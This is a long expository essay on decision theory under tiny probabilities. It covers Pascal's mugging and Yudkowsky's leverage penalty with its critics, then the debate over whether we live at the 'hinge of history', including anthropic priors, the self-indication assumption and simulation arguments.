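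An argument that counts only people misses some cases. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal extra days of his own life, so there are no other people to count, and a different mugger might threaten an enormous number of pigs. Yudkowsky instead counts every point in the network of causes and effects. Very few points can each have a unique influence on 3↑↑↑3 others, whether these are people, pigs or days. The argument still requires the network to be finite, and it relies on the disputed rule that one should reason as if one had been picked at random from everyone in it.

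### Pascal's Muggle

A penalty steep enough to defeat the mugger may also be too steep for any evidence to overcome. Yudkowsky uses the name "Pascal's Muggle" for someone who applies a penalty that steep, after the non-magical people in the Harry Potter books who fail to notice magic.

A stranger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex lives, and the listener refuses, putting the chance that anyone could do so much good at about one in a googolplex. A gap then opens in the sky and shows the stranger at a keyboard, while people in the next street scream. He offers to rearrange the planets and let observatories confirm it. The listener is now willing to believe that the stranger runs the simulation they live in, but still can't believe that five dollars will save a googolplex people.

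Given the prior, the refusal is correct. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, the listener needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of a googolplex. No human experience can provide evidence that strong, because the chance that the listener's neurons accidentally rearranged themselves and produced a hallucination is always greater than one in a googolplex. Yudkowsky imagines someone receiving a million bits of sensory data a second for a century, with at least a one in a trillion chance of error in each bit. The likelihood ratio could then be at most a 1 followed by about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> zeros. Yudkowsky generously allows 10<sup>26</sup> zeros, but a googolplex has 10<sup>100</sup>.

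In the second half of the story, the listener works at a physics institute, where a colleague discovers simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. The listener works out that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run computations and create about a googolplex people, unless humanity destroys itself first. People now on Earth could therefore affect a googolplex lives, so the listener concludes that the equations must be wrong.

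The colleague wonders whether her actions might cancel out exactly and make no difference to the future. The listener thinks this suggestion is hopeless. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so her share of influence over the future can hardly be less than one part in ten trillion, and a ten-trillionth of a googolplex is still practically a googolplex.

This objection is more serious than the scene in the alley, which nobody needs a policy for. Physicists do need to be able to accept a well-supported theory whatever it implies about the number of our descendants, so a rule that forbids this is unreasonably skeptical.

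### A billion lives, whatever the number

Yudkowsky later noticed that the listener can act sensibly without believing the stranger. Suppose the stranger promises to save 3↑↑↑3 lives and the listener's prior is 1 in 3↑↑↑3. That morning, the listener would have given less than a one in a billion chance of seeing the sky open. If the sight is a billion times more probable when the stranger is honest, the probability rises to a billion in 3↑↑↑3, and the expected value is:

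3↑↑↑3 lives × (10<sup>9</sup> ÷ 3↑↑↑3) = 10<sup>9</sup> lives

An expected billion lives saved for five dollars is an excellent bargain, so the listener pays despite being almost certain that the stranger is lying. If the stranger had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives, the prior would have been lower by the same factor that the promise was larger, and the expected number would still have been a billion. The number of lives promised cancels out, so only the strength of the evidence affects the decision.

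This is the purest form of discounting for size. A listener who discounts this way ignores the size of a number that comes with no supporting evidence, but still responds to proof. A stranger therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, such as by adding a few more arrows to the number.

Yudkowsky still found the reasoning suspiciously clever. He was uneasy about someone handing over money while believing it had only a billion in 3↑↑↑3 chance of doing any good. If the sky opened, he expected to conclude that his prior had been too low and to start listening carefully.

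The mugger can reply that if some sight would persuade Yudkowsky, and no sight can have a likelihood ratio above a 1 followed by 10<sup>26</sup> zeros, then his present credence can't be much below 1 divided by that number. Even a credence that small, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3 lives, gives an enormous expected value, so he should pay at once.

Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency and blames it on limited computing power. A person might give a mathematical statement a 50 per cent chance of being true, then see a lemma that makes it obvious and give the lemma and the statement together 90 per cent. The two answers are inconsistent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than one of its parts, but the person has just learned what their assumptions imply. Someone who gives a definite claim a prior of 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> and then encounters evidence favouring it by ten billion to one should likewise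 suspect both the evidence and the prior. Yudkowsky insists that they must actually encounter the evidence, not just imagine it.

### The improbability of living on Earth now

The real universe is small enough for evidence to overcome the leverage penalty. Yudkowsky assumes, very loosely, that the galaxies we could reach might support 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived on Earth so far, for no more than a century or so each, and he supposes that their decisions together determine whether that future happens. As before, he allows for about ten decisions of similar importance in settling each fate. The penalty then gives a prior of:

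10<sup>11</sup> × 10 ÷ 10<sup>80</sup> = 10<sup>−68</sup>

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, and 2<sup>226</sup> is about 10<sup>68</sup>, so it takes about 226 bits to bring the claim up to even odds. The table applies the same calculation to other numbers from arguments about the future.

| Lives that depend on people so far | Prior under the leverage penalty | Bits needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|
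| 10<sup>16</sup> (a habitable Earth) | 10<sup>−4</sup> | 13 |
| 10<sup>52</sup> (Bostrom's brain emulations) | 10<sup>−40</sup> | 133 |
| 10<sup>80</sup> (Yudkowsky's illustration) | 10<sup>−68</sup> | 226 |
| A googolplex | about 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10<sup>100</sup> |

Yudkowsky thinks a person can get the 226 bits of evidence by looking around a room. If the future holds 10<sup>80</sup> centuries of life, only 10<sup>11</sup> of them are lived in biological bodies on an early Earth. A person who sees an ordinary street and remembers an ordinary childhood has experiences that hardly any other beings will have. These experiences are about 10<sup>69</sup> times more probable for an early human than for a being picked at random, which is enough to overcome the prior.

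He also mentions that the eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, but the argument depends more on how rare experiences like ours are. A blank wall fills the eye with as many bits as a newspaper showing the date, but seeing one is little evidence of when one is alive if people in the distant future also look at blank walls. If future civilisations ran 10<sup>20</sup> simulations of early Earth for every real one, most people with experiences like ours would be in a simulation, and their average influence on the future would be 10<sup>20</sup> times smaller. Yudkowsky replies that the leverage penalty gives no reason to believe in those simulations when the stakes are only 10<sup>80</sup>.

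Nearly all the improbability lies in being an early human at all, which most people are quite sure they are. Being unusually influential even for an early human adds little more. Suppose that about 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that saves the future. They are one in ten million of the 10<sup>11</sup> early humans, so believing you are one of them takes another 23 bits of evidence. Someone who remembers working on such a project, or donating to it online, has evidence of that strength unless a great many people falsely remember doing so.

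Hanson's argument justifies a penalty that cancels out the size of the stakes in a stranger's unsupported promise. For claims about humanity's future, the evidence that we live early offsets almost all of this penalty, because that evidence grows with the size of the claimed future. To keep the discount, its defenders have to deny that our experiences are as rare as they seem.

One can still doubt whether a particular donation would do any good, because the 226 bits are evidence only about who someone is and when they live. Nudge trials and charity estimates bear on that question. Yudkowsky thought it was probably a bad idea to apply the lessons of the mugging to real charities.

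### Why the leverage penalty needs a partner

A leverage penalty alone gives the wrong answer even before a stranger offers any evidence for his claim. If the chance of saving N lives is exactly 1/N, the stranger's promise to save N lives for five dollars is worth one life in expectation, and five dollars is a very good price for a life. In Yudkowsky's example, the listener bargains, and the stranger agrees to save one five-hundredth as many people for a penny. The smaller promise is 500 times as probable, so the listener now expects to save one life for a penny.

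The sums also fail to converge. A 1/N chance of saving N lives contributes one life to the total, and so does a 1/(N + 1) chance of saving N + 1 lives, and so on forever. Adding the complexity penalty solves this. If it takes K bits to describe the hypothesis in which N lives are at stake, the contribution becomes:

N × (1/N) × 2<sup>−K</sup> = 2<sup>−K</sup>

With a suitable encoding of the descriptions, these contributions add up to no more than 1, however large N is. The stranger's offer is then worth a tiny fraction of a life until he produces some evidence. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply to this combination, because the probabilities of the vast hypotheses fall too fast for any computable formula to give a positive lower bound on them.

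Yudkowsky asked what kind of reality would make the combined penalty accurate as well as convenient. His best answer was a collection of all the universes that programs can describe. Universes with simpler programs would receive larger shares of reality, and each universe would divide its share among its parts. In a universe with 3↑↑↑3 parts, each part would be 1/3↑↑↑3 as real as the whole. Yudkowsky called what was being shared out "magical reality fluid" to remind himself that he was confused about it. He knew of no better prior, but said that somebody might find a hole in this one within the hour. He later changed his description of the problem from "semi-open" to "wide-open".

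### Does anyone believe odds that long?

Alex Mennen, writing on LessWrong in December 2017, argued that the leverage penalty solves a problem people don't have. The penalty seems necessary only if 3↑↑↑3 lives matter 3↑↑↑3 times as much as one. Mennen calls this assumption the linear utility hypothesis and thinks ordinary preferences refute it. Suppose humanity can either be certain of growing into a civilisation of 10<sup>100</sup> happy people or take a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 10<sup>102</sup> happy people and a 90 per cent chance of immediate extinction. The gamble has ten times the expected number of lives. Mennen expects almost everyone to think it crazy, even though it involves neither a tiny probability nor a suspicious stranger.

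Mennen also doubts that people who refuse the mugger think the chance that he is honest is only 1 in 3↑↑↑3. In one scenario, the sky has opened and the stranger adds that if he is telling the truth about the lives, a certain small company will announce a merger next week. Anyone who still thought the chance that he was honest was only a billion in 3↑↑↑3 wouldn't use the tip to bet on the merger with a bookmaker, because there would be no astronomical prize to make up for the improbability. Mennen thinks most people would see an opportunity, which suggests that they find the stranger far more credible than the penalty allows.

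Mennen doesn't accept limited computing power as an excuse. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 1 in 10<sup>12</sup> chance of seeing the sky open, and would give the stranger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest if it did. They should already put the chance that he is honest at 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> or more. Anyone who can follow the thought experiment can do this multiplication. Mennen concludes that if they still refuse to pay, it is because there is a limit to how much they care about any outcome, however many lives it involves. That limit would be part of their values, so it would explain the refusal without supporting the claim that large numbers are less believable.

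Mennen's argument against the penalty itself was less successful. Mennen imagined 3↑↑↑3 copies of the listener, one of whom meets a genuine simulator in disguise. If that copy refuses to pay, the simulator kills all the others. Because every copy reasons alike, the listener is choosing a policy for all of them and doesn't have to be the one copy whose choice counts, so Mennen concluded that the penalty does not apply. Critics replied that the listener must also consider an equally large universe with the usual rate of liars and no simulators, where a policy of paying makes a vast number of copies lose five dollars for nothing. Since that universe is much more probable, they argued, the listener should refuse.

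In a follow-up, *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, Mennen answers with a larger universe that holds (3↑↑↑3)<sup>2</sup> copies, of whom 3↑↑↑3 each meet a genuine simulator. This universe favours paying, one of the same size that contains only liars favours refusing, a still larger one with simulators favours paying, and so on without end. Mennen compares the problem to asking whether 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … equals 0 or 1. Mennen accepts that considering only a few outcomes in the original argument was a mistake, and now holds that someone who values every life equally gets no answer, and so still has no reason to pay.

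Mennen grants that the sums would converge if the parts of the universe shared a fixed total of importance, as in Yudkowsky's speculation, but sees no strong reason to think they do. The disagreement is therefore about whether to place the limit on probabilities or on values. Bounding values is simpler, and was de Blanc's preferred solution. But a limit low enough to make people refuse the mugger might also make them indifferent to well-established differences between very large numbers of lives.

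### Refusing as a policy

Zvi Mowshowitz, another writer on rationality, would refuse to pay the stranger before the sky opens and would pay afterwards, but denies that the leverage penalty is the reason. Mowshowitz's *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017) calls the penalty "a crude hack" and puts the chance that the stranger is genuine well above one in a googolplex. Mowshowitz would refuse because a habit of paying invites more muggers. Robbers carry guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would use bananas if people paid robbers who pointed those at them.

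Someone who can open the sky has little to gain by lying for five dollars, because the display must cost more than that and he has easier ways to get money. Ordinary fraudsters can't copy him, so paying him doesn't encourage them.

Mowshowitz would therefore treat promises of 3↑↑↑3 and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives alike if the only support for the number is that somebody said it. A number that others can check deserves a proportionate response. Someone who can verify that a project will save 20,000 birds should care much more than if it would save 2,000, but a figure that a pamphlet's designer picked to impress readers should not have that effect. Mowshowitz adds that people can fool themselves in the same way, by writing down larger exponents for projects they already like. Even so, it is a mistake never to get more excited about an opportunity after calculating a bigger impact.

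Mowshowitz also suggests that scope insensitivity evolved to protect us against mugging, since we can see that one child in front of us is real, but ten thousand whom somebody describes might not be. A commenter objected that our ancestors rarely heard large numbers, and that the effect begins with two people, since appeals for one child have raised more than appeals for two or eight. Mowshowitz replied that our ancestors often had to deal with two people, and that a general habit formed in such cases would extend to thousands. Both are guessing. Surveys that measure disbelief, like the one about Lofoten, can't test the idea, because an inherited habit needn't appear as conscious doubt.

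Another commenter pointed out a gap in the policy argument. The harm from encouraging muggers is limited to our world, so without a leverage penalty, even a tiny chance of saving a googolplex lives outweighs it. Mowshowitz answered that people in other worlds face similar choices, so a policy of paying would do damage there too, and that they can't all be the one person who saves everybody. On average, each person can expect to save at most about one life, which is Hanson's counting argument again. Mowshowitz also conceded that, before one meets the stranger, the probability that such an offer is genuine must be tiny.

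Policy therefore gives a good reason not to reward unsupported numbers, which is useful for donors who deal with fundraisers. But it can't replace the leverage penalty for someone who values all lives equally and sets no limit on how much they can care.

### Many possible muggers

Hiller and Hasan continue Bostrom's dialogue in a way that tests whether Pascal can simply choose a steep enough function. In *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023), he refuses to name a single probability and instead gives a formula. The chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss is:

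1 ÷ (10<sup>6</sup> × (x + 1,000))

No single promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. Pascal also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with a probability of 1 in 2<sup>x</sup>, which makes the whole offer worth about two billionths of a day. The mugger then introduces his boss, who will have 2<sup>x</sup> colleagues silently promise x days whenever he does. The 2<sup>x</sup> colleagues cancel the 1 in 2<sup>x</sup> probability, so each possible promise now contributes up to a millionth of a day, and the infinitely many possible promises add up to an infinite total. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10<sup>18</sup> that the colleagues are serious, but dividing an infinite total by 10<sup>18</sup> leaves it infinite.

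Pascal can rescue himself by replacing x with 2<sup>x</sup> in his formula. The mugger complains that he is changing his beliefs merely to avoid paying, and Pascal admits he has no independent reason for the new formula. Hanson's argument could have given him one. With the colleagues included, Pascal's choice would determine whether x × 2<sup>x</sup> days of bliss occur. Positions with that much influence must be correspondingly rare, so Pascal would be applying the same rule to a larger promise.

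Hiller and Hasan choose another solution, based on the "many gods" reply to Pascal's original wager. In their version, a stranger asks what might happen if Pascal keeps his wallet. Perhaps one of the colleagues will reward him with just as many days of bliss because he refused. Both this story and the mugger's sound absurd, and Pascal has no reason to think this one less likely. The mugger drew attention only to the remote possibilities that favor handing over the wallet. Once Pascal also considers those that favor keeping it, the two sets cancel out, and he can decide on ordinary grounds. Hiller and Hasan stress that he isn't ignoring small probabilities in general. The small chance that a drive will worsen climate change still counts, because staying at home has no matching chance of doing the same harm.

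Yudkowsky had already rejected this kind of answer. The mugger's words are some evidence, and they would have to support both possibilities equally to an absurd number of decimal places, because with 3↑↑↑3 lives at stake the slightest imbalance would decide the matter. Hiller and Hasan reply that the evidence may well favour refusing, since a being with unlimited powers would hardly need Pascal's wallet, and a request for it suggests an ordinary thief. But by the same reasoning, a hole in the sky can favour paying, and their solution then puts no limit on how much Pascal should give. Under the leverage penalty, the strength of the evidence sets that limit.

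## How improbable is it that we live at the most influential time?

The leverage penalty comes from counting how many fates each person could control. MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, counts people instead. If an enormous number of people will ever live, it would be a remarkable coincidence for those alive now to be better placed to do good than nearly everyone else. Philosophers call the claim that people alive now are in this position the "hinge of history" claim, after a phrase of Derek Parfit's.

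Two views would support the claim that we live at the most influential time. One is the time of perils hypothesis, that extinction risk is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. The other, which MacAskill calls value lock-in, is that people will soon invent a technology that lets whoever controls it fix civilisation's values indefinitely. The usual candidate for this technology is AI far more capable than humans.

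### MacAskill's base rate

MacAskill measures how influential a time is by how much expected good someone could do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it. Because the measure is based on what a person could do, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would become and could have steered him away from politics was highly influential even if they did nothing. The measure also takes knowledge into account, so a hunter-gatherer who could have shaped the whole human future but had no way of finding out was not influential in this sense.

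He chose the definition to help donors decide whether to give now or save. At 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, so donors who care about the distant future have a strong reason to wait unless today's opportunities are unusually good.

The prior comes from the self-sampling assumption, the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all observers of one's kind. If 5.4 million people live in Scotland, a Scot who knows nothing else should put the chance of being among the 100 funniest at 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill treats influence in the same way. If humanity settles a thousandth of the stars in the Milky Way, and each supports a billion people per century for a billion years, about a trillion trillion people (10<sup>24</sup>) are still to come. The chance of being among the million most influential is then:

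10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>24</sup> = 10<sup>−18</sup>

The chance that we live at the most influential time is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of drawing three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance is one in 100 million.

### Unlikely claims and fishy ones

A low prior doesn't always justify disbelief, as Karnofsky's example of a randomly generated number showed. MacAskill makes the same point with a pack of cards. A shuffled pack can be in any of about 10<sup>68</sup> orders, yet anyone who watches a dealer lay the cards face up is right to believe the order they see.

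But suppose the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace of each suit in turn. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce this order as any other, but it could also be that nobody shuffled the pack. If an observer had given that only a 1 in a million chance beforehand, and an unshuffled pack always comes out in perfect order, the odds that nobody shuffled are now about 10<sup>62</sup> to 1.

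MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" if it is improbable and there is a reasonably plausible rival explanation of why it seems true. For the hinge of history claim, the rival explanation is that we have reasoned badly. People notice events in their own time more easily than events in the distant past or future. People who want more done about extinction risk also have a motive to judge it high. More than two thousand years ago, the Chinese statesman Li Si urged his ruler to conquer the neighbouring states, saying it was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

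Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 10 million to raise the probability that we live at the most influential time from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10. If the probability started at one in a million trillion, the ratio would have to be about 10<sup>17</sup>. A randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance has a likelihood ratio of around 3, and statisticians describe a ratio of 100 as decisive. The arguments for the time of perils and value lock-in are informal, mostly concern events that haven't happened, and have had little outside scrutiny. MacAskill doubts that they are much stronger evidence than one good trial.

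An earlier version of the argument, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019), estimates the likelihood ratio in another way. If this century were the most influential, we would almost certainly see signs of it. But people who lived through the rise of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars could have seen such signs too. If just one of the past hundred centuries showed equally convincing signs without being the most influential, the ratio is at most about 100.

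### Mogensen's correction

Mogensen (2022) objects in *The hinge of history hypothesis* that MacAskill has changed the claim. In MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live, which can be true only if humanity survives. Parfit thought our time was the hinge because our survival is in doubt. If we learned that MacAskill's version was true, we would know that humanity was safe for a very long time, so lowering the risk of extinction this century would not be urgent.

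Mogensen's remedy is to say that the expected number of future people is astronomical. Someone can believe this and still fear that extinction is close. But with this wording, MacAskill's prior no longer follows. Let N be the number of people from now on, in millions. If we knew N, the chance of being among the million most influential would be 1/N. Since we don't, we have to average 1/N over all the possibilities, each weighted by its probability:

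prior = Σ (1/n) × P(N = n) = E(1/N)

The calculation should average 1/N over the possible population sizes N, which gives E(1/N), rather than average the population first and then divide, which gives 1/E(N). The two results can differ enormously, because large populations have the most effect on E(N) and small ones on E(1/N). Mogensen supposes a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. For the other 90 per cent, the table uses MacAskill's figure of a trillion trillion people.

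| Future | Probability | People from now on | Chance of being in the top million | Contribution to the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present generation is the last | 10% | 7.7 billion | 1 in 7,700 | 1 in 77,000 |
| Humanity settles the galaxy | 90% | 10<sup>24</sup> | 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> | about 1 in 10<sup>18</sup> |

The prior is therefore about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than one in a million trillion. It would be somewhat lower if we also compared ourselves with the past, since at least 100 billion people have already lived. Mogensen replies that a donor deciding whether to spend or save needs to compare the present only with the future.

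In the 2019 post, MacAskill originally made the mistake that Mogensen describes. He gave civilisation a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years, calculated from this an expected lifespan of a million centuries, and set the prior for our century at one in a million. In March 2020 he added a correction, saying that the prior is 1/n if civilisation lasts n centuries, and that the claim worth discussing is that we both live at the most influential time and have an enormous future ahead.

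Mogensen's mathematics is right, but it doesn't make the joint claim more probable. Nearly all of the higher prior comes from the first row of the table, where nobody follows us. People in that row might still be influential in MacAskill's sense, because they could have prevented the extinction and failed to. But if people now alive do prevent it, they will be in the second row, in a position only one person in 10<sup>18</sup> occupies. Anyone who expects humanity to survive because of what we do now still has to explain that coincidence.

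### Being early and being influential

Like Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks that the coincidence lies mostly in living so early. MacAskill's own figures support this. About 10<sup>11</sup> people have lived so far. If 10<sup>24</sup> people will ever live, the chance of being among the first 10<sup>11</sup> is 10<sup>−13</sup>. If the million most influential people are all in this early group, the chance that an early person is one of them is 10<sup>6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>11</sup>, or 1 in 100,000. MacAskill's prior of 10<sup>−18</sup> is the product of these two chances, so thirteen of its eighteen factors of ten come from living early and five from being influential.

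If we accept Yudkowsky's evidence that we live early, raising the remaining probability of 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a likelihood ratio of about 10,000. That ratio is still far more than a clinical trial provides, but knowing one's own job or bank balance can provide much of it.

This calculation assumes that the most influential people live early, which Shlegeris finds plausible even before looking at the details. A volcanic eruption could have wiped out a small early population, whereas no single disaster could kill everyone once people have settled regions of space too far apart to affect one another. Shlegeris also argues that MacAskill's reasoning counts against saving money to do good later. Investments grow over time, so the earliest savers could eventually do more good than almost anyone after them. Someone who doubts that we have exceptional influence because it would be too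 great a coincidence should be just as doubtful that we could gain it through compound interest.

We could instead doubt that we are early, either because the future will be short or because our surroundings are not what they seem. Shlegeris illustrates the first possibility with the 2019 figures. If civilisation has a 0.01 per cent chance of lasting a trillion years and every century is equally dangerous, the risk of extinction per century is about one in a billion. MacAskill's original reasoning would imply that our century is about that safe. Shlegeris would instead estimate the length of the future from present dangers, because we know more about them than about the next trillion years. If nuclear weapons alone carry a 0.1 per cent risk per century, and later centuries are no safer, humanity can expect to last about a thousand centuries.

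### A prior that favours early times

Toby Ord, commenting on the 2019 post, accepted that no available evidence could overcome MacAskill's prior but thought it was the wrong prior. He argued that an event such as extinction or value lock-in can happen only once, so if it happens early it can't happen later. The chance of it happening in a given century should therefore fall over time, instead of staying the same up to some arbitrary end date.

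Ord's illustration starts from Laplace's rule of succession. If something could have happened in each of n periods and never has, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next one. Our species has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred a variant that halves this figure. He also preferred to measure history in lives instead of years, which raises the chance to about 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on the variant, because about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. Ordinary evidence could easily lift it above 10 per cent.

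MacAskill answered that the rule gives absurd results for other superlatives. The first person ever would have to assign a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person in history, even if billions were sure to follow. If there were only ever three people, the rule would make their chances of being the strongest 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12. These should add up to 1, since one of the three must be the strongest, but they add up to 3/4. The result also depends on whether one starts counting from the origin of mammals, of our species or of farming. MacAskill added that the rule would have led one to expect the most influential people to be in the past.

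Ord replied that he wouldn't use the rule for superlatives like strength when the total population is fixed. He would use it only if the number of people to come were radically unknown, or if an event that happened once couldn't happen again later. He partly conceded the last point. Measured in centuries, the rule gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that humanity would get this far without a decisive event. That is evidence against the rule, but it doesn't quite rule it out. Ord and MacAskill were also discussing different claims. A decisive event could be likely this century even if nobody now alive could do much about it, and then we wouldn't be influential in MacAskill's sense.

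Ord's prior, which resembles a rule by Richard Gott, also bears on claims of astronomical stakes. Under Gott's rule, there is an x per cent chance that we are among the first x per cent of all people, so the chance that the total population will be at least k times the number so far is 1/k. This is the power rule with an exponent of exactly 1. Each tenfold range of possible populations adds about 230 billion people to the expected total. With no upper limit on the population, the expected total is infinite, so Ord saw no threat to the case for preventing extinction. But with any limit, the expected total is surprisingly modest. It is about 3 trillion with a maximum of 10<sup>24</sup> people, and still under 10 trillion with a maximum of 10<sup>52</sup>.

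### A prior that keeps being wrong

In the 2019 post, MacAskill put the probability of the hinge of history claim at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, far above one in a million trillion, though he called this range made-up and very unstable. He placed it that high because we live early, on a single planet, during unusually fast growth.

MacAskill considers growth the strongest of these reasons. If the world economy grew by even 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would then produce 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow, which makes our period of fast growth exceptional. Someone who thinks it just 10 per cent likely that the most influential time falls in such a period should give at least a 10 per cent chance that we live within the most influential 10,000 years. This doesn't show that our century matters more than the next few.

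Gregory Lewis, another participant in the discussion, asked why MacAskill trusted these considerations so much more than the arguments for particular dangers. Moving from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1,000 requires a likelihood ratio of about 100,000. If informal points about growth and planets can justify that, Lewis saw no reason why informal arguments about AI or engineered diseases couldn't justify another factor of 100. Lewis also noted that MacAskill's final estimate spanned only a factor of ten, although his possible priors ranged from 10<sup>−18</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup>.

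Lewis's most general objection is that we should lose confidence in a prior each time something happens that was extremely unlikely on that prior. Suppose I am 99 per cent confident in a prior that gives some event a one in a million chance, and 1 per cent confident in a rival prior that gives it a 10 per cent chance. If the event happens, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the rival. Carl Shulman thought that such events had already happened. On a prior that spreads importance evenly over time, it would be astonishing for life to reach the Moon during humanity's first million years, or for farming to lead to the modern world within 10,000.

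Another commenter replied that these events are firsts, and that firsts tend to cluster near the beginning. For example, the first year in which anybody is called Steve probably comes early, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. MacAskill objected that nobody yet knows whether the Moon landing or the spread of farming will matter more than what comes later. His objection is reasonable, because the hinge of history claim is about a maximum, the most influential time. But extinction and permanent lock-in would each be both a first and a last, and a prior suited to maxima can't by itself show that they are improbable this century.

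Lewis also worried that the prior would let people settle questions without investigating them. Before anyone had modelled the climate effects of a nuclear war, a philosopher could have dismissed nuclear winter because it would make the present too important. Yudkowsky's listener made the same mistake about dark energy. MacAskill broadly agreed with Lewis that the base rate works better as a reason to lower one's overall estimate than as the starting point for the calculation.

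### Waiting for better-informed people

Lewis also pointed out that no donor can send money to people a million years away. MacAskill therefore considers a narrower claim, that we are among the most influential of the people who will live in the next thousand years. If there are 100 billion of them, the prior for being in the top million is 1 in 100,000, which is far higher than it would be if the calculation included everyone in the vast future.

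Against this narrower claim, he relies more on a second argument, that influence has been rising. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, accepted slavery, and knew nothing of asteroid impacts. We would rather such a person had passed their money on to us. Our descendants will probably know much more than we do, so they may wish we had done the same for them.

Mogensen doubts that this establishes a trend, because it shows that we are more influential than earlier people but provides little evidence about whether people in 1600 were more influential than those before them. He adds that donors need to know whether spending is better than saving, and the returns from both may have risen together. MacAskill has since come to think that we are entering one of the most critical periods in history, and he discussed this change of mind in an interview with 80,000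 Hours, a career advice organisation.

### The self-indication assumption

The self-sampling assumption leads to the notorious doomsday argument. Mogensen (2019), in *Doomsday rings twice*, explains the argument with two hypotheses, one that 100 billion people will ever live and the other that 100 trillion will. Suppose you are the 60 billionth person. A random member of the smaller population is a thousand times as likely to have that position as a random member of the larger one. If you were 95 per cent confident in the larger population, learning your position should reduce your confidence to about 2 per cent.

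Many philosophers avoid this conclusion by adding the self-indication assumption, which raises the credence of a hypothesis in proportion to the number of observers it contains, the reverse of discounting for size. The larger population becomes a thousand times more probable because of its size, which cancels the thousandfold reduction from finding yourself so early in it, and you are 95 per cent confident again. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that every rival view has to accept the doomsday argument.

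The same cancellation removes most of the improbability from the hinge of history claim. The self-indication assumption gives a future of 10<sup>24</sup> people 10<sup>13</sup> times as much credence as one that ends with the first 10<sup>11</sup>, which exactly offsets the improbability of being among those first 10<sup>11</sup>. The remaining factor of 10<sup>5</sup> is unaffected, because the assumption has no bearing on whether early people hold the influence or on which of them do. MacAskill, who accepts self-indication, makes this point briefly and refers readers to Mogensen for the details.

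Mogensen claims that more than this survives. He supposes that 10 billion people live through the time of perils and that nobody else is as important as they are. These people make up a tenth of the smaller population but only a ten-thousandth of the larger one, so discovering that you are one of them seems to favour early extinction by a thousand to one. Mogensen argues that self-indication can't cancel this, because the evidence from your position in space and time has already offset its effect. He counts your importance as further evidence because you can know that you are early without knowing that you are important.

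His figures don't support this last step. The important people are all among the first 100 billion, whichever hypothesis is true. Someone who knows they are in that group has a 1 in 10 chance of being important on either hypothesis, so learning that they are important doesn't favour either one. As Mogensen says, being early doesn't guarantee being important, but this doesn't make importance new evidence about how long humanity will last.

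Mogensen instead leans towards doubting that we have the influence. Our attempts to reduce the risk of extinction may come to nothing in the workings of large institutions, leaving us powerless to prevent it. This doubt requires no view about how many people will ever live.

Self-indication also has a consequence that is hard to accept. In Bostrom's thought experiment, physicists have two theories left, one on which the universe contains a trillion trillion observers and one on which it contains a trillion times more. A philosopher tells them they don't need to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because self-indication already makes the second a trillion times as probable. Carlsmith (2022), in *A Stranger Priority?*, suggests accepting even this conclusion, since self-sampling can make someone extremely confident that a fair coin will land heads before anyone has tossed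 it.

Carlsmith warns that self-indication brings back pessimism in another form. We see no sign of alien civilisations, so something must usually stop life from spreading through space. If this usually happens after civilisations reach our stage, many more of them get this far, and more observers are in our position. Self-indication therefore favours the view that the main danger lies ahead of us. It also favours the view that we live in a computer simulation, if advanced civilisations would create many simulated people with experiences like ours.

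### Simulated Earths

A civilisation that could support astronomical numbers of lives could also run astronomical numbers of simulations, including detailed ones of planets like ours. MacAskill suggests in a 2019 post that the most influential time in history would be an especially popular subject, just as historians today study the industrial revolution more than most periods. If our time seems to be the most influential, that is some evidence that we are in a simulation of that time. People in a simulation probably have no vast future to protect, because simulating one would take far more computing power than simulating a century.

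Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, works out how much this dilutes our influence. In a simplified version, suppose that a civilisation's far future will contain N times as much conscious life as its planet does now, and that a fraction F of that life will consist of simulations of planets at our stage. There will then be F × N simulated Earths for each real one, and the chance of being on the real one is 1 ÷ (1 + FN). Since only people on the real Earth can affect the far future, the amount of life at stake, in units of all present life, is on average:

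N ÷ (1 + FN)

The table uses Tomasik's estimate of one in a million for F.

| Size of the far future (N) | Simulated Earths for each real one | Expected life at stake, relative to the present |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>3</sup> | 0.001 | about 1,000 |
| 10<sup>6</sup> | 1 | 500,000 |
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10<sup>6</sup> | about 10<sup>6</sup> |
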